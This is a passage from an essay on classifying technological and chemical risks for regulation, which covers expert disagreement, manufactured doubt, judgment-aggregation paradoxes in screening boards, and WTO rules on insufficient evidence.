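The novelty of spraying is disputed, even though nobody has ever done it on a large scale. A supporter can point out that volcanoes do it naturally, and that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by roughly half a degree for a year or so. An opponent will reply that one eruption is nothing like decades of continuous spraying. RECIPES notes that when a technology only slightly adjusts an older one, people have already worked out how to measure its possible harms. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether spraying is close enough to a volcano for this to hold, so calling it novel amounts to rejecting the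 comparison.

Irreversibility is a better candidate because, like persistence, it determines whether people can correct a mistake, whatever the mistake turns out to be. It is also partly physical. Stratospheric aerosol injection is reversible in one sense, since the particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two. But if a government stopped suddenly after decades of spraying, the warming it had been masking would arrive very quickly, so in practice it might not be able to stop. Both claims are widely accepted, yet the two camps would still have to agree on whether "reversible" refers to the particles or to the policy.

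Everyone would agree that the scale is global, but scale alone is weak evidence of danger. The 35 chemicals that served as the harmless group in the chemicals test were included because the United States produced so much of them. In the 2004 sequence, scale leads only to an extended risk assessment, which relies on probabilities. Precautionary appraisal depends on novelty and on whether the models are adequate, and the camps dispute both. Their agreement on scale would therefore send the proposal to the experts rather than to precautionary appraisal.

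### Accepting a proxy without proving it

A defender of proxies can reply that this standard is too strict. Drivers accept a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour because anyone can check it, it applies to everyone, and it is roughly sensible, even though nobody has proved that driving becomes dangerous at that speed. In the same way, a proxy for risk can be used without proof that it measures danger, as long as both sides accept it as a way of deciding which procedure to use. They may accept it for different reasons.

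This argument is partly convincing for chemicals. Renn and colleagues suggest that a chemist could apply the filters to a new molecule before it is made, using estimated values. A company might welcome that even if it thought the cut-offs too strict, because it could drop a product that would fail them before spending money on it. An environmental group might accept the same cut-offs because they don't require anyone to be harmed first. EU chemicals law has adopted a rule of this type. Under the REACH regulation, in force since 2007, regulators can identify a substance as being of very high concern because it is very persistent and very bioaccumulative, without showing that it is toxic.

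People accept a rule more readily when it covers thousands of products and few of them know how their own will be classified. A company with 500 substances may lose three to a cut-off but gain some certainty about the rest. When a rule covers a single technology, everyone can work out beforehand how it would be classified. Supporters of stratospheric spraying would reject any definition of irreversibility that covered it, and opponents would reject any that did not, so their argument about the definition would really be about how to classify spraying.

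Legislators can still impose a cut-off that the two sides have not agreed on, as the EU did with the training-compute threshold in its AI law. Such a rule is easy to check and gives everyone the same answer, but its authority comes from the legislature, not from agreement between the two sides. To defend the number, officials would need either settled cases to compare it with or a view about how dangerous the technology is.

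## Sorting by the fact that experts disagree

An official can see that EFSA, EMA and BfR disagree about bisphenol A without knowing which of them is right. Renn and colleagues counted conflict between institutions as a sign of ambiguity. One could go further and make disagreement the test, classing a hazard as uncertain or ambiguous if competent experts disagree about it, whichever of them turns out to be right.

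### What an onlooker can learn from a dispute

Two friends in a restaurant work out their share of the bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have often disagreed about such sums, and a calculator has shown each right equally often. David Christensen uses this example in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011). He notes that even philosophers who usually defend sticking to one's opinion accept that the friends should now be much less sure. A waiter who overheard them would have no reason to prefer either answer.

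An official who cannot assess a mouse study is in much the same position as the waiter. She can see that two competent agencies have read the study differently, and this gives her a reason to doubt that it settles the matter. She can reach that conclusion without favouring either agency.

This also seems to solve the problem of the untested solvent. One toxicologist thought short tests were adequate, so calling the solvent uncertain meant assuming she was wrong. But the class could describe what officials can know rather than what the best-informed expert knows. In *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, Andy Stirling similarly treats uncertainty as a state of knowledge, not a condition of the world, and thinks people can only know how uncertain something is from a particular point of view. The confident toxicologist could accept the label on these terms. She may know the solvent is safe,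 but she can also see that the official has no way to tell whether she or an equally qualified opponent is right.

The argument is weaker for an agency that employs its own toxicologists. Christensen describes two equally reliable people who assess the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20%. One says 20% and the other says 80%. He argues that a competent third person should end up below 50%, because she has the evidence as well as the two opinions. An agency with its own experts must therefore either join the dispute by using its own reading of the evidence, or consider only the fact that experts disagree and ignore what it knows about the evidence.

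### Which class disagreement points to

Disagreement among competent people is a good reason not to call a risk simple, but it helps much less in choosing among the other three classes.

In *Science and trans-science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions of fact "trans-scientific" if scientists can be asked them but cannot answer them. One example was whether very low doses of radiation cause mutations. If the effect was proportional to the dose, he expected 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that standard-setting bodies then accepted, to raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. A direct experiment would have needed about 8 billion mice to detect this rise with 95% confidence.

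At one point Weinberg treats disagreement among experts as the mark of a trans-scientific question. Everyone agreed that a boiling water reactor without additional safeguards would suffer a catastrophe if all its safety rods failed just as the turbine tripped. Weinberg called the question of whether all the rods could ever fail together trans-scientific because experts with sound credentials disagreed about it. But experts also disagreed about whether emergency cooling systems would work. Small experiments in Idaho had raised doubts about the systems, and other experts had severely challenged the experiments. Weinberg called this question scientific because further experiments and analysis could answer it.

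Experts disagreed in both cases, so something else must have separated them. Weinberg relied on a judgement about whether more research would settle the matter. An official using IRGC's classes needs the same judgement to tell a complex risk from an uncertain one, and experts often dispute that judgement too. A letter to the journal *Minerva* about Weinberg's article also pointed out that he had mixed together questions nobody could ever answer and questions nobody could answer yet.

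Disputes about evidence and disputes about values can also look the same to an outsider. Two experts who disagree about whether a dam is "safe" may agree on its probability of failure but disagree about how much risk people downstream should tolerate. Requiring dissenters to write down their reasons would help. *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis* discusses proposals for expert committees to publish minority reports, or dissenting opinions like those of the US Supreme Court. An official could then see what the disagreement was about, but would still have to decide whether research could resolve it.

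Sorting by disagreement also requires deciding how much disagreement is enough. Sheila Jasanoff, in *Judgment Under Siege*, regards incoherence, not consensus, as the normal state of knowledge in many areas of science that bear on policy. If she is right, a rule triggered by any disagreement would put most contested risks in the same one or two classes, and the classes would no longer help anyone choose a procedure. Officials could set a threshold, such as two national agencies or a tenth of the specialists in a field, but to apply it they would have to count experts, which requires deciding who qualifies as one.

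### Who counts as an expert

In trade law, a version of this question is when a government may rely on a minority of scientists. Philosophers usually start from the independence principle, which says that in deciding how far to trust someone who disagrees with you, you should not use the reasoning that led you to your side of the dispute. Otherwise you could dismiss any critic on the grounds that you are right and she is therefore wrong. An official following this principle would judge how reliable each expert is without relying on either side's reasoning about the hazard.

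The principle works well in the restaurant because the friends have a shared track record. It could work for some regulators too. Suppose two teams of hydrologists disagree about whether a planned flood barrier will hold. If both teams have forecast the same rivers for twenty years, an official can compare their forecasts with the measured water levels without having to understand either team's model of the barrier.

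When people disagree about nearly everything, the principle leaves them too little to judge each other by. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who says that most people are deluded and that only those with foil hats can think straight. The man disputes almost every belief one might use to assess him. Christensen also discusses a more ordinary case from Adam Elga (2007), in which Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and many related moral, religious and factual questions. Elga suggests that once Ann sets all of these aside, there is no fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. Christensen is less sure, since Ann may still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. But these qualities are better evidence that Beth is worth listening to than that she is likely to be right about abortion.

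A new technology can put an official in a similar position. Nobody has a record of predicting its harms, and the two sides may disagree about which methods are sound. The official can still use degrees and publications as evidence, but if one side argues that the standard training teaches people to overlook the hazard, the value of a degree is also in dispute.

Christensen considers two rules for such cases:

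- Move towards the other person's view unless you have independent reason to think that you are the more reliable one.
- Move towards it only as far as you have independent reason to think that the other person is about as reliable as you are.

He prefers a rule of the second kind, because the alternative would require large concessions to the man in the foil hat. Officials could use either kind of rule to decide who counts as an expert. If they counted everyone they could not independently disqualify, almost anybody could change a risk's class. If they counted only people with demonstrated reliability, they would exclude cranks, but they might find no experts at all on a really new hazard. The hazard would then look settled because there were no experts to disagree about it, even though nobody understood it well enough to qualify as one.

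The independence principle is disputed. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to it and defends a revised version. That debate matters less to an official who has not formed a view about the hazard, since she has no reasoning of her own to set aside.

Very wide disagreement can also be a sign that one source is unreliable. Christensen imagines a world in which 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, while the other 1% come from a careless publisher and are right only 1% of the time. Two good almanacs would differ on a given fact about one time in 25. If two almanacs differ on 17 facts in a row, one of them almost certainly came from the careless publisher. The other probably has nearly all of those facts right, so the disagreement does not make them uncertain.

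Someone who owns one of the almanacs and has good reason to trust its publisher can conclude that the stranger's copy is the bad one. An official comparing two strangers' almanacs learns only that one of them is worthless, and she would have to check a few facts elsewhere to find out which. For a real hazard, she might compare the two sides' answers to related questions that have since been settled, if there are any.

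Bisphenol A is one of the easier cases by this standard. EFSA, EMA and BfR are public bodies with relevant expertise and no product to sell, so an official can take their disagreement seriously without first deciding what the mouse study means. Studies that manufacturers paid for are harder to handle.

### Paying for disagreement

Christensen thinks another person's disagreement should change your mind only to the extent that it is likely to be sincere. This condition mostly excludes jokes when friends are splitting a restaurant bill, but it matters more in regulation, because companies can pay for research that creates the appearance of a dispute.

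*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how tobacco companies funded studies that questioned the link between smoking and lung cancer. An executive at one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". Later, oil companies and conservative think tanks cast doubt on human-caused climate change. The Social Science Research Council lists the Heartland, Cato and Marshall institutes among these think tanks, and reports that Oreskes and Conway called the strategy a "scientific Potemkin Village", an impressive front with little behind it.

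Critics can create a visible dispute with little research. *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, by the philosophers Biddle and Leuschner (2015), examines the attacks on the "hockey stick" graph, which Michael Mann and two colleagues published in the late 1990s. The graph shows a sharp rise in northern temperatures in the twentieth century. In 2003 two critics, neither of them a climate scientist, published a paper against it that used an incorrect version of the data. A US senator used the paper to oppose a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions. In 2005 the critics published another objection, this time to the statistics. Biddle and Leuschner say the critics had treated the pattern that represented global warming as noise and discarded it.

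A congressman then demanded extensive records from Mann and later held hearings. The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the work and largely supported it, with high confidence for the last 400 years and less for earlier centuries. But an official who classified climate change in 2005 by checking scientific journals for conflicting papers would have found some.

Pressure of this kind may also hide disagreement. Biddle and Leuschner cite studies that found the UN climate panel's reports had consistently underestimated emissions and sea-level rise. One possible reason is that scientists are normally careful to avoid false alarms. Another is that some feared attack if they made stronger claims. A few told Oreskes and Conway this, but Biddle and Leuschner say the explanation needs further investigation. If fear did play a part, the public record contained too little dissent from people who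 thought the risks were greater, as well as too much from people who thought they were smaller.

### Whether officials can discount bad dissent

An obvious remedy is to leave manufactured dissent out of the count. Biddle and Leuschner propose four conditions which together are enough to make dissent harmful to the growth of knowledge, given how societies currently organise science and industry:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis under attack would probably have severe consequences outside science.
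- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
- Those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Biddle and Leuschner do not include motives in their conditions. People's motives are hard to establish, and scientists who want money or fame often do good work. They also do not claim that dissent is harmless whenever one of the conditions is not met.

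Bisphenol A shows how the condition about standards can work. In a 2005 review of low-dose studies, 90% of the government-funded studies linked the chemical to adverse effects, and none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies had used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, the hormone bisphenol A resembles. A US National Toxicology Program panel had said that researchers should choose animals that respond to the type of substance they are testing. An official could have someone check whether the rats respond by giving them a known oestrogen. This check would not depend on whether bisphenol A is harmful, so it satisfies the independence principle.

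Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that the usual criteria for identifying bad dissent are flawed. Katherine Furman, in a review of the book, summarises their objection to a test of financial interest. Such a test would catch tobacco-funded scientists, but also Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccine safety with investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the UN's climate panel with investments in alternative energy. De Melo-Martín and Intemann find that tests of good faith and of credentials also exclude useful critics or miss bad ones.

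Two objections in *The Fight Against Doubt* apply fairly directly to Biddle and Leuschner's conditions. The first, as Jesús Zamora Bonilla (2020) explains in a review of the book, is that scientists in a field often agree on its standards only because the standards are broad, and they disagree about how to apply them. The rat studies were an easy case because experts had written down a specific rule. The dispute over the hockey stick's statistics was much harder for an outsider, who would have needed help to tell a violation of good practice from an ordinary disagreement about method. The second objection is that the social risks can't always be assessed objectively.

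Zamora Bonilla thinks the book demands too much, because people recognise many things by their resemblance to familiar cases, without strict criteria, and might recognise bad dissent in the same way. This is plausible in ordinary life, but an official has to give reasons to the company whose studies she discounts. If she says that its scientists remind her of the tobacco industry, the company can compare them to Galileo instead. The *Wall Street Journal* presented one critic of the hockey stick graph in a similar way.

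Still, an imperfect test may be good enough for classification. De Melo-Martín and Intemann worry mainly about efforts to discourage or suppress dissent, and their earlier paper *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* calls targeting dissent "both misguided and dangerous". An official can leave a study out of her count without stopping its authors from publishing, and she can reconsider if their evidence improves. The main danger is that she discounts a correct warning and leaves a real hazard on the routine path.

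### Who gains from calling a risk uncertain

Tobacco and oil companies gained from doubt because governments were waiting for stronger proof before acting. Where doubt leads to precaution instead, as under IRGC's scheme, a product's opponents and companies that sell substitutes have a reason to exaggerate it. Making disagreement a trigger for precaution therefore shifts the incentive to manufacture doubt but doesn't remove it. The total amount of manufactured doubt might fall, because a product's makers can usually afford more research than its opponents.

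Biddle and Leuschner's conditions are not much help with dissent that exaggerates a danger. Andrew Wakefield's claims about the MMR vaccine, which protects children against measles, mumps and rubella, seemed to give scientific support to people who doubted its safety. The claims were wrong, and refusing the vaccine exposed children to measles. But the claims do not meet all four conditions, because they did not protect the vaccine's producers at the public's expense. If regulators had treated the vaccine as an uncertain risk because of this disagreement and restricted it as a precaution, they would have made the harm worse.

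People also compete over the labels themselves, because labels affect who has the authority to decide. Jasanoff (1987), in *Contested boundaries in policy-relevant science*, studied this in US disputes about carcinogens. When an agency proposed a rule, opponents exposed weak points in the science behind it, and the agency then had to build a plausible scientific case for its decision. Scientists, officials and interest groups each tried to define terms such as "trans-science", "risk assessment" and "peer review" in ways that would give them the right to interpret the evidence.

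Suppose a chemical gives mice tumours at high doses, but nobody knows whether it harms people at low doses. If the agency can call this a question of policy, it can adopt a cautious assumption and write the rule, whereas if the manufacturer can call it a question of science, it can ask the agency to wait for a review by outside scientists. Each side may sincerely believe its label is right, but it also benefits from using it.

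IRGC's classes could produce similar contests. A company that expects a panel of toxicologists to favor its product will want it classed as "complex", while a campaign group with public support will prefer "ambiguous". Both can cite the same disagreement among experts.

Weinberg hoped scientists would say honestly where science ended, though he admitted they would often disagree about it. He wanted them to settle scientific questions among themselves, and he thought trans-scientific ones were better suited to hearings in which opposing sides could question each other. When the scientists John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin fought bitterly with most of their colleagues in the nuclear field over low-level radiation, he noticed that neither side was quite willing to call the question unresolvable. An official who classed the risk as uncertain because they disagreed would have been adopting Weinberg's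 opinion, which neither side held.

### When the experts seem to agree

Officials who treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty are likely to find agreement reassuring, but Stirling gives a reason for caution. He argues that people who want business to continue as usual gain from turning uncertainty into a calculated risk, because a single number looks objective and hides the assumptions behind it. Whoever gets their number accepted also determines how uncertain the matter appears to everyone else. Presenting the unknown as a calculable risk is therefore an exercise of power, even if the people doing the calculation do not intend it.

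Stirling's example is nuclear safety. Regulators used models to estimate that a given reactor would have a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million years. Stirling counts one such release at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011, which gives a rate of more than one per 4,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, the world's roughly 400 reactors would have a large release about every ten years.

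Four events are a small sample, and the same tsunami caused the three at Fukushima. Counting those three as one accident would halve the rate to about one in 8,000, still more than a hundred times the models' estimate. Weinberg had already called such calculations suspect in 1972, because nobody could prove that they covered every way a reactor might fail.

Experts may also appear to agree because they cannot argue in public. Weinberg compared the noisy American debate about reactors with the Soviet one, which he called "practically inaudible". Until shortly before he wrote, Soviet pressurised water reactors had no containment shell, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material after a severe accident. Soviet engineers insisted that such an accident was not credible. An official who sorted reactors by visible disagreement would have put the American ones in a more cautious class than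 the Soviet ones, even though the Soviet ones had less protection.

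## How a screening board reaches a classification

In the examples so far, one official chooses the class, relying on an expert's opinion, a proxy or the fact that experts disagree. IRGC's 2005 white paper assigns this choice to a group, the screening board. A group may notice mistakes that one official would miss, and people who lose an argument may accept the outcome more readily if they took part in it.

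### Who has a seat

The board includes members of the team that will assess the risk and people's concerns about it, risk managers (the officials who will later choose the measures), and key stakeholders such as companies, campaign groups and other public agencies. IRGC calls their discussion a "design discourse" because the members design the process that follows. They choose the approach to assessment, prioritize risks, decide whom to involve and set the conditions for later steps, but they do not decide whether the risk is acceptable.

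Stakeholders may find it hard to keep to questions of design, since they know that the class affects the burden of proof. Tait's *Risk Governance of Genetically Modified Crops* (2008) describes how scientists and companies presented the crops as a radical break with earlier products when they were looking for money, but stressed continuity with plant breeding, baking bread and brewing beer in papers for regulators. The 2004 screening model treated substantial novelty as one sign of scientific uncertainty, so a company's representative on a screening board would have had good reason to play down the crops' novelty.

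The general public has no seat on the board and joins the process only after the board has classed a risk as ambiguous. The board therefore has to judge whether there is a serious conflict of values without the participation of most of the people who hold those values. Later versions of the scheme let public discussion start during pre-assessment if ambiguity is high, but someone still has to recognise the ambiguity first.

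Organised groups are an imperfect substitute for the public. Tait reports that statistically valid surveys generally found that at most 30% of people would avoid buying or eating genetically modified food, while the press gave the impression that most Europeans rejected it. Farmers, apart from organic ones, were almost entirely absent from the debate. A board drawn from the most active groups would probably have overestimated public opposition and heard little from the people who would plant the crops. However, Tait is a critic of the European campaigns, and willingness to eat a food only roughly measures whether people approve of how regulators handled it.

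### The test cases

After the white paper, IRGC tested its framework on seven topics: genetically modified crops, acrylamide in food, listeria in cheese made from unpasteurised milk, nature-based tourism, a Japanese river dam, energy security in the Baltic region and nanotechnology. The results came out as a book in 2008. IRGC says experts in each field addressed the topics, and it mentions no screening boards.

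The studies of crops and acrylamide examine past events that happened without the framework, so no board sat in either case. Tait herself placed the crops in the ambiguous class. She thinks risk analysts should make this judgement from the nature and quality of the evidence, which would leave out the managers and stakeholders whom IRGC wanted on the board. She argues that in Europe the class came instead from public concern, which reflected how companies, regulators and campaigners had described the technology before there were any products to test.

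In *Acrylamide Risk Governance in Germany* (2008), Bonneck asks in hindsight whether the framework would have helped. Acrylamide is an industrial chemical that causes cancer in animals. In October 2001 Sweden's National Food Administration learned that a laboratory had found high levels of it in baked potatoes. The agency suspected a crisis was coming, ran its own tests and announced the results on 24 April 2002 at a press conference attended by 150 journalists.

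A board could have met during those six months, but it would have been hard to keep the results confidential. Information was already leaking, as agency staff had told colleagues in other countries and the laboratory had advertised its expertise in a customer magazine. Every company or campaign group on the board would have been another possible source of leaks, and the researchers still wanted to get their paper through peer review. The agency did hold an internal meeting with Swedish food manufacturers shortly before the announcement, which gave one group of stakeholders a hearing but was far from a design discourse.

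IRGC could not have given a board any legal authority. Morgan, Florin and colleagues (2025), in *The International Risk Governance Council*, describe it as a neutral forum for policymakers, scientists and companies. Its work at its last host university ended in 2023, so whether a mixed board would classify risks well is still largely a theoretical question. Part of that question has an exact answer, because mathematicians and philosophers have studied how groups combine their members' judgements.

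### Three members and three questions

Suppose the Swedish agency had convened a three-member board in early 2002. The members would answer three questions about acrylamide in food and call the risk simple only if every answer was yes.

The first member, a toxicologist, thinks the animal studies show how acrylamide causes tumours, and that standard methods can turn their results into a reliable estimate of the risk to people. But she expects a serious conflict over how far the state should interfere with what people fry. The second member, a risk manager, accepts the mechanism and sees no conflict of values, because he thinks nobody wants a carcinogen in food. But he distrusts the probabilities, because the animals received far higher doses than people do. The third member, who represents food manufacturers, thinks cancer statistics set a reliable upper limit on the risk. She also sees no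 conflict of values, but she denies that anyone has established how acrylamide would cause cancer in humans.

| Member | Do we know the causal mechanism? | Are the probabilities reliable? | Are values free of serious conflict? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicologist | Yes | Yes | No | Ambiguous |
| Risk manager | Yes | No | Yes | Uncertain |
| Manufacturers' representative | No | Yes | Yes | Complex |
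| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Simple |

Each question gets two yeses, so the board declares the risk simple and hands it to regulators and industry experts for an ordinary rule. All three members think this classification is wrong, and none of them has reasoned badly. Each votes no on a different question, and the other two outvote them.

A larger board can be more likely to classify a risk as simple even though every member has an objection. Suppose each member has exactly one of three equally probable objections, independent of the other members' objections. If the board takes a majority vote on each objection, it will classify the risk as simple about 22% of the time with three members and about 57% of the time with nine. This is because an objection that a third of people share is less likely to get a majority on a larger board. Real members influence each other, so these figures are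 only an illustration.

IRGC describes a discussion rather than a vote, but a chair who takes the questions one at a time and records the general view on each is doing much the same thing as counting majorities, and could reach the same result.

### Why changing the voting threshold does not help

The board's answers follow the same pattern as an example in List and Pettit's *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2002). Three employees who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions, so each condition has majority support, yet all three vote against buying the guard. Legal scholars had already noticed a similar problem in courts, where one majority of judges may find that a contract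 was valid and another may find that the defendant broke it, while only a minority finds him liable.

List and Pettit prove that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. They consider any procedure that turns the members' judgements into collective ones and meets three conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The procedure accepts every combination of judgements that rational members could hold.
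- **Anonymity.** The result stays the same if members swap their judgements with each other.
- **Systematicity.** The procedure treats all propositions alike, so if exactly the same people accept two propositions, the group accepts both or rejects both.

No such procedure can guarantee that the group's judgements are complete (it accepts either each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from its other judgements). The theorem applies to groups of at least two members whose propositions include two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the negations. For the screening board, "this risk is simple" is the claim that all the favourable answers are true.

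Requiring a two-thirds majority would not solve the problem, because that rule also meets the three conditions. The board has to give up one of the conditions or leave some questions undecided.

### What the board could do instead

The simplest change is to skip the questions and vote on the class. Nobody on the acrylamide board would vote for "simple", but the other three classes would get one vote each. The board could break the tie by treating the classes as a scale, since each class adds a group of participants to the one before. The middle vote is "uncertain", because two of the three members want to involve at least the affected stakeholders and two do not want to go as far as civil society. This method works for deciding whom to involve, but it is less convincing for other consequences of the class, because an ambiguous risk does not call for more precaution than an uncertain one.

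Direct voting also leaves the board without an agreed reason. If a manufacturer asks why its product was classified as uncertain, the agency can report the vote, but it cannot say that the board found the probabilities unreliable, because most members thought they were reliable.

The members could instead talk until their views fit together better, even if they still disagree. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proves that the paradox disappears if the members can be arranged in a single line so that, on each question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. With an odd number of members, the middle member is then in the majority on every question, so the board's answers match hers and are consistent because hers are.

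The acrylamide board does not meet this condition because, however its members are ordered, the one in the middle says no to a question that the other two answer yes. It would meet the condition if the risk manager persuaded the toxicologist that the probabilities are unreliable. The members could then be ordered with the toxicologist on the left, the manager in the middle and the manufacturers' representative on the right. The board would accept the mechanism, reject the probabilities and see no serious conflict of values, so it would classify the risk as uncertain.

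Discussion will not always achieve this. After early European field trials of genetically modified crops found no hazards, companies lobbied for looser rules and activists demanded stricter tests. Tait concludes that no amount of evidence will change the minds of people who oppose a technology on principle, and others would say the same of people with a financial stake in it.

The board could also give some questions priority. In List and Pettit's version, the group votes on certain propositions and accepts whatever follows from them, even if most members reject the conclusion. This restores consistency, but on the acrylamide board it gives "simple" again. If the board instead let one member's doubt decide an answer as no, every answer would be no, and the class would depend on which question came first. Acrylamide would be ambiguous under the later rule that gives ambiguity precedence, and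 uncertain under the 2004 order.

Members may also disagree about which question deserves priority. List and Pettit point out that "one individual's conclusion may be another's premise". The risk manager might be surer that acrylamide is not a routine matter than he is of any answer in the table. He would then start from that judgment and conclude that at least one of the majority's three yeses is a mistake.

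A chair with power to settle paradoxical cases would solve the problem, but would give one member a special role. A very high threshold would treat all members alike but leave many questions open. List has shown that a group voting on *k* propositions, counting each with its negation as one, will avoid inconsistency if it accepts only those with more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes. With three questions plus "is the risk simple?", *k* is four, so a board of twelve would need ten votes to accept a proposition. The three-member board would need unanimity, and the only proposition all its members accept is that acrylamide is *not* simple. That finding is useful, but it does not determine which procedure to follow. IRGC has a fallback for boards that cannot reach consensus.

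The board might also assign several classes at once. Toxicologists could study the mechanism while stakeholders negotiate a margin of safety and a citizen panel discusses how far the state should regulate cooking. This would answer each member's objection, but the agency would have to pay for three procedures and would still need a rule for when their recommendations differ.

### Sorting many hazards

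Classifying a whole list of hazards raises a separate problem. Suppose three members are sorting five food hazards into IRGC's four classes. They agree that a new sweetener is uncertain and that genetically modified crops are ambiguous. Each thinks that one of the other three hazards is simple and two are complex, but the first member picks choking on nuts as the simple one, the second picks food poisoning from eggs and the third picks mercury in fish. If they vote on each hazard in turn, all three are classed as complex by two votes to one, so the board finds no simple risk even though every member thinks the list contains one.

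Maniquet and Mongin (2016), in *A theorem on aggregating classifications*, show how serious this becomes if no class may stay empty. Let there be *n* members, *m* hazards and *p* classes, with *p* ≥ 3 and *m* ≥ *p*. Each member *i* has a classification *c*ᵢ, which puts every hazard in exactly one class and at least one hazard in every class. A procedure *F* takes any set of such classifications and produces a collective one, *c* = *F*(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ), which must also leave no class empty. Two further conditions apply:

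- **Independence.** If every member puts a hazard in the same class as before, the board does too, whatever has happened to the members' views of other hazards.
- **Unanimity.** If all members put a hazard in the same class, so does the board.

Under these conditions there is always a dictator, one member *j* such that *c* = *c*ⱼ whatever the others think. A board that classifies each hazard separately, respects unanimous opinions and always fills every class must therefore copy one member's list.

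Weakening unanimity does not help much. *Classification aggregation without unanimity* (Cailloux and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general impossibility that implies Maniquet and Mongin's theorem. In place of unanimity, it requires only that, for any hazard and any class, some combination of opinions would put that hazard in that class.

A real screening board can usually avoid the theorem's result, because IRGC's scheme does not require every class to contain a hazard. If the board may leave a class empty, such as the one for simple risks, it can put each hazard in the class with the most votes, with a fixed rule for ties, without making anyone a dictator. The theorem also does not apply to a board that has fewer hazards than classes or may put a hazard in several classes. It therefore does not affect a board that considers only acrylamide, although the paradox of the three questions can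 still arise.

The no-empty-class condition would matter to an agency that had a separate office for each class and refused to leave any office idle. Maniquet and Mongin give the example of a conservation camp where supervisors propose who should plant trees and who should open trails, and every task needs at least one worker. Relaxing the condition slightly may not change the results much, since Filmus, in *Classification aggregation*, finds similar ones under a weaker, probabilistic version.

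The agency could instead give up independence and compare the votes across the list, which would ensure that at least one hazard is classed as simple. A product's class would then depend on what else was on the list. A company's product could move to a stricter class because the members had changed their minds about another item, such as eggs.

### Who chooses the board

None of these rules helps if the two sides disagree about who should vote. When a board splits into two camps that give opposite answers to every question, the paradox doesn't arise, because the larger camp wins every vote and its answers are consistent. Whoever appoints the members then determines the class by deciding which camp is larger.

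For bisphenol A, someone would have to decide whether the board's toxicologists come from EFSA or from BfR. Taking equal numbers from each would imply that the two readings of the mouse study deserve equal weight, which one side might dispute. Allocating seats in proportion to opinion among toxicologists would again require someone to decide who counts as an expert. The agency could appoint a committee to choose the members, but the two sides could then argue about the committee.

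Perhaps the candidates could decide among themselves who sits on the board. Maniquet and Mongin's theorem extends a 1997 result by Asa Kasher and Ariel Rubinstein about groups whose members vote on who belongs. Suppose three or more candidates each list who should sit on the board, and every list includes at least one candidate and leaves out at least one. If the outcome must also include some candidates and exclude others, the same two conditions again produce a dictator. The candidates can avoid this by allowing the outcome to include everyone. They could then admit anybody who appears on at least one list, but that rule also admits anybody who lists himself.

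One reply to this regress is that a fair procedure can bind people who disagree about the result. In commercial arbitration, each side often appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. The two sides need only accept this method of appointment, even if each thinks the other is wrong about the contract and has picked a bad arbitrator. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends majority voting on related grounds in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He argues that people who disagree about justice still need a common course of action, and that a vote gives each person's opinion equal weight.

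This reply can stop the regress at any level where the parties accept the method. EFSA and BfR might each name two toxicologists and let those four choose a chair, without first agreeing about the mouse evidence. Parties accept such an arrangement more easily when they expect to meet again over many chemicals, since each will sometimes benefit from it, and when the class leaves the losing side a chance to win the argument during the appraisal.

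But the parties' acceptance does not bind people who were never asked. Arbitration usually has two parties, both named in a contract, while acrylamide affects everyone who eats fried potatoes. A fairly appointed board can also choose the wrong class. If it wrongly classifies a solvent as simple, the workers who use it get the routine procedure and suffer the same liver damage as they would under a biased board. Someone who expects a very large and irreversible harm may reasonably refuse to be bound by the vote. A manufacturer who loses can also refuse, by suing the agency and asking the court to review the class.

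## How a classification is challenged in law

When a manufacturer sues over a risk class, judges check whether the classifier followed the rules set by legislators. Those rules specify who chooses the class, which class applies until someone shows otherwise, and how the other side can object. The judges are unlikely to rule on whether the product is safe, because they are badly placed to settle an argument between toxicologists and usually avoid doing so.

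In law, a presumption is a conclusion that stands until someone disproves it. The party with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Trade disputes about food and farm products show how both work when governments disagree about the science.

### Insufficient evidence and leftover doubt

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may restrict imports to protect human, animal or plant health, but they normally need a risk assessment that supports the restriction. When the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 of the WTO's agreement on such measures allows a government to act provisionally on the information it has. The government must then look for the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

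The agreement's distinction is close to IRGC's boundary between complex and uncertain risks, though the agreement does not use IRGC's classes. The importing government first decides which side of the boundary a risk falls on, and an exporting country can then challenge that decision before a WTO panel.

Prévost (2005) identifies a dispute over apples as the first in which "insufficient" had to be interpreted. Japan was trying to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. Neven and Weiler (2006) explain in *One Bad Apple?* that infected fruit exudes an ooze, which wind, rain, insects and birds carry to open flowers. Japan accepted American apples only from disease-free orchards with a 500-metre buffer zone and three inspections a year. The United States objected that mature, healthy-looking apples do not spread the disease.

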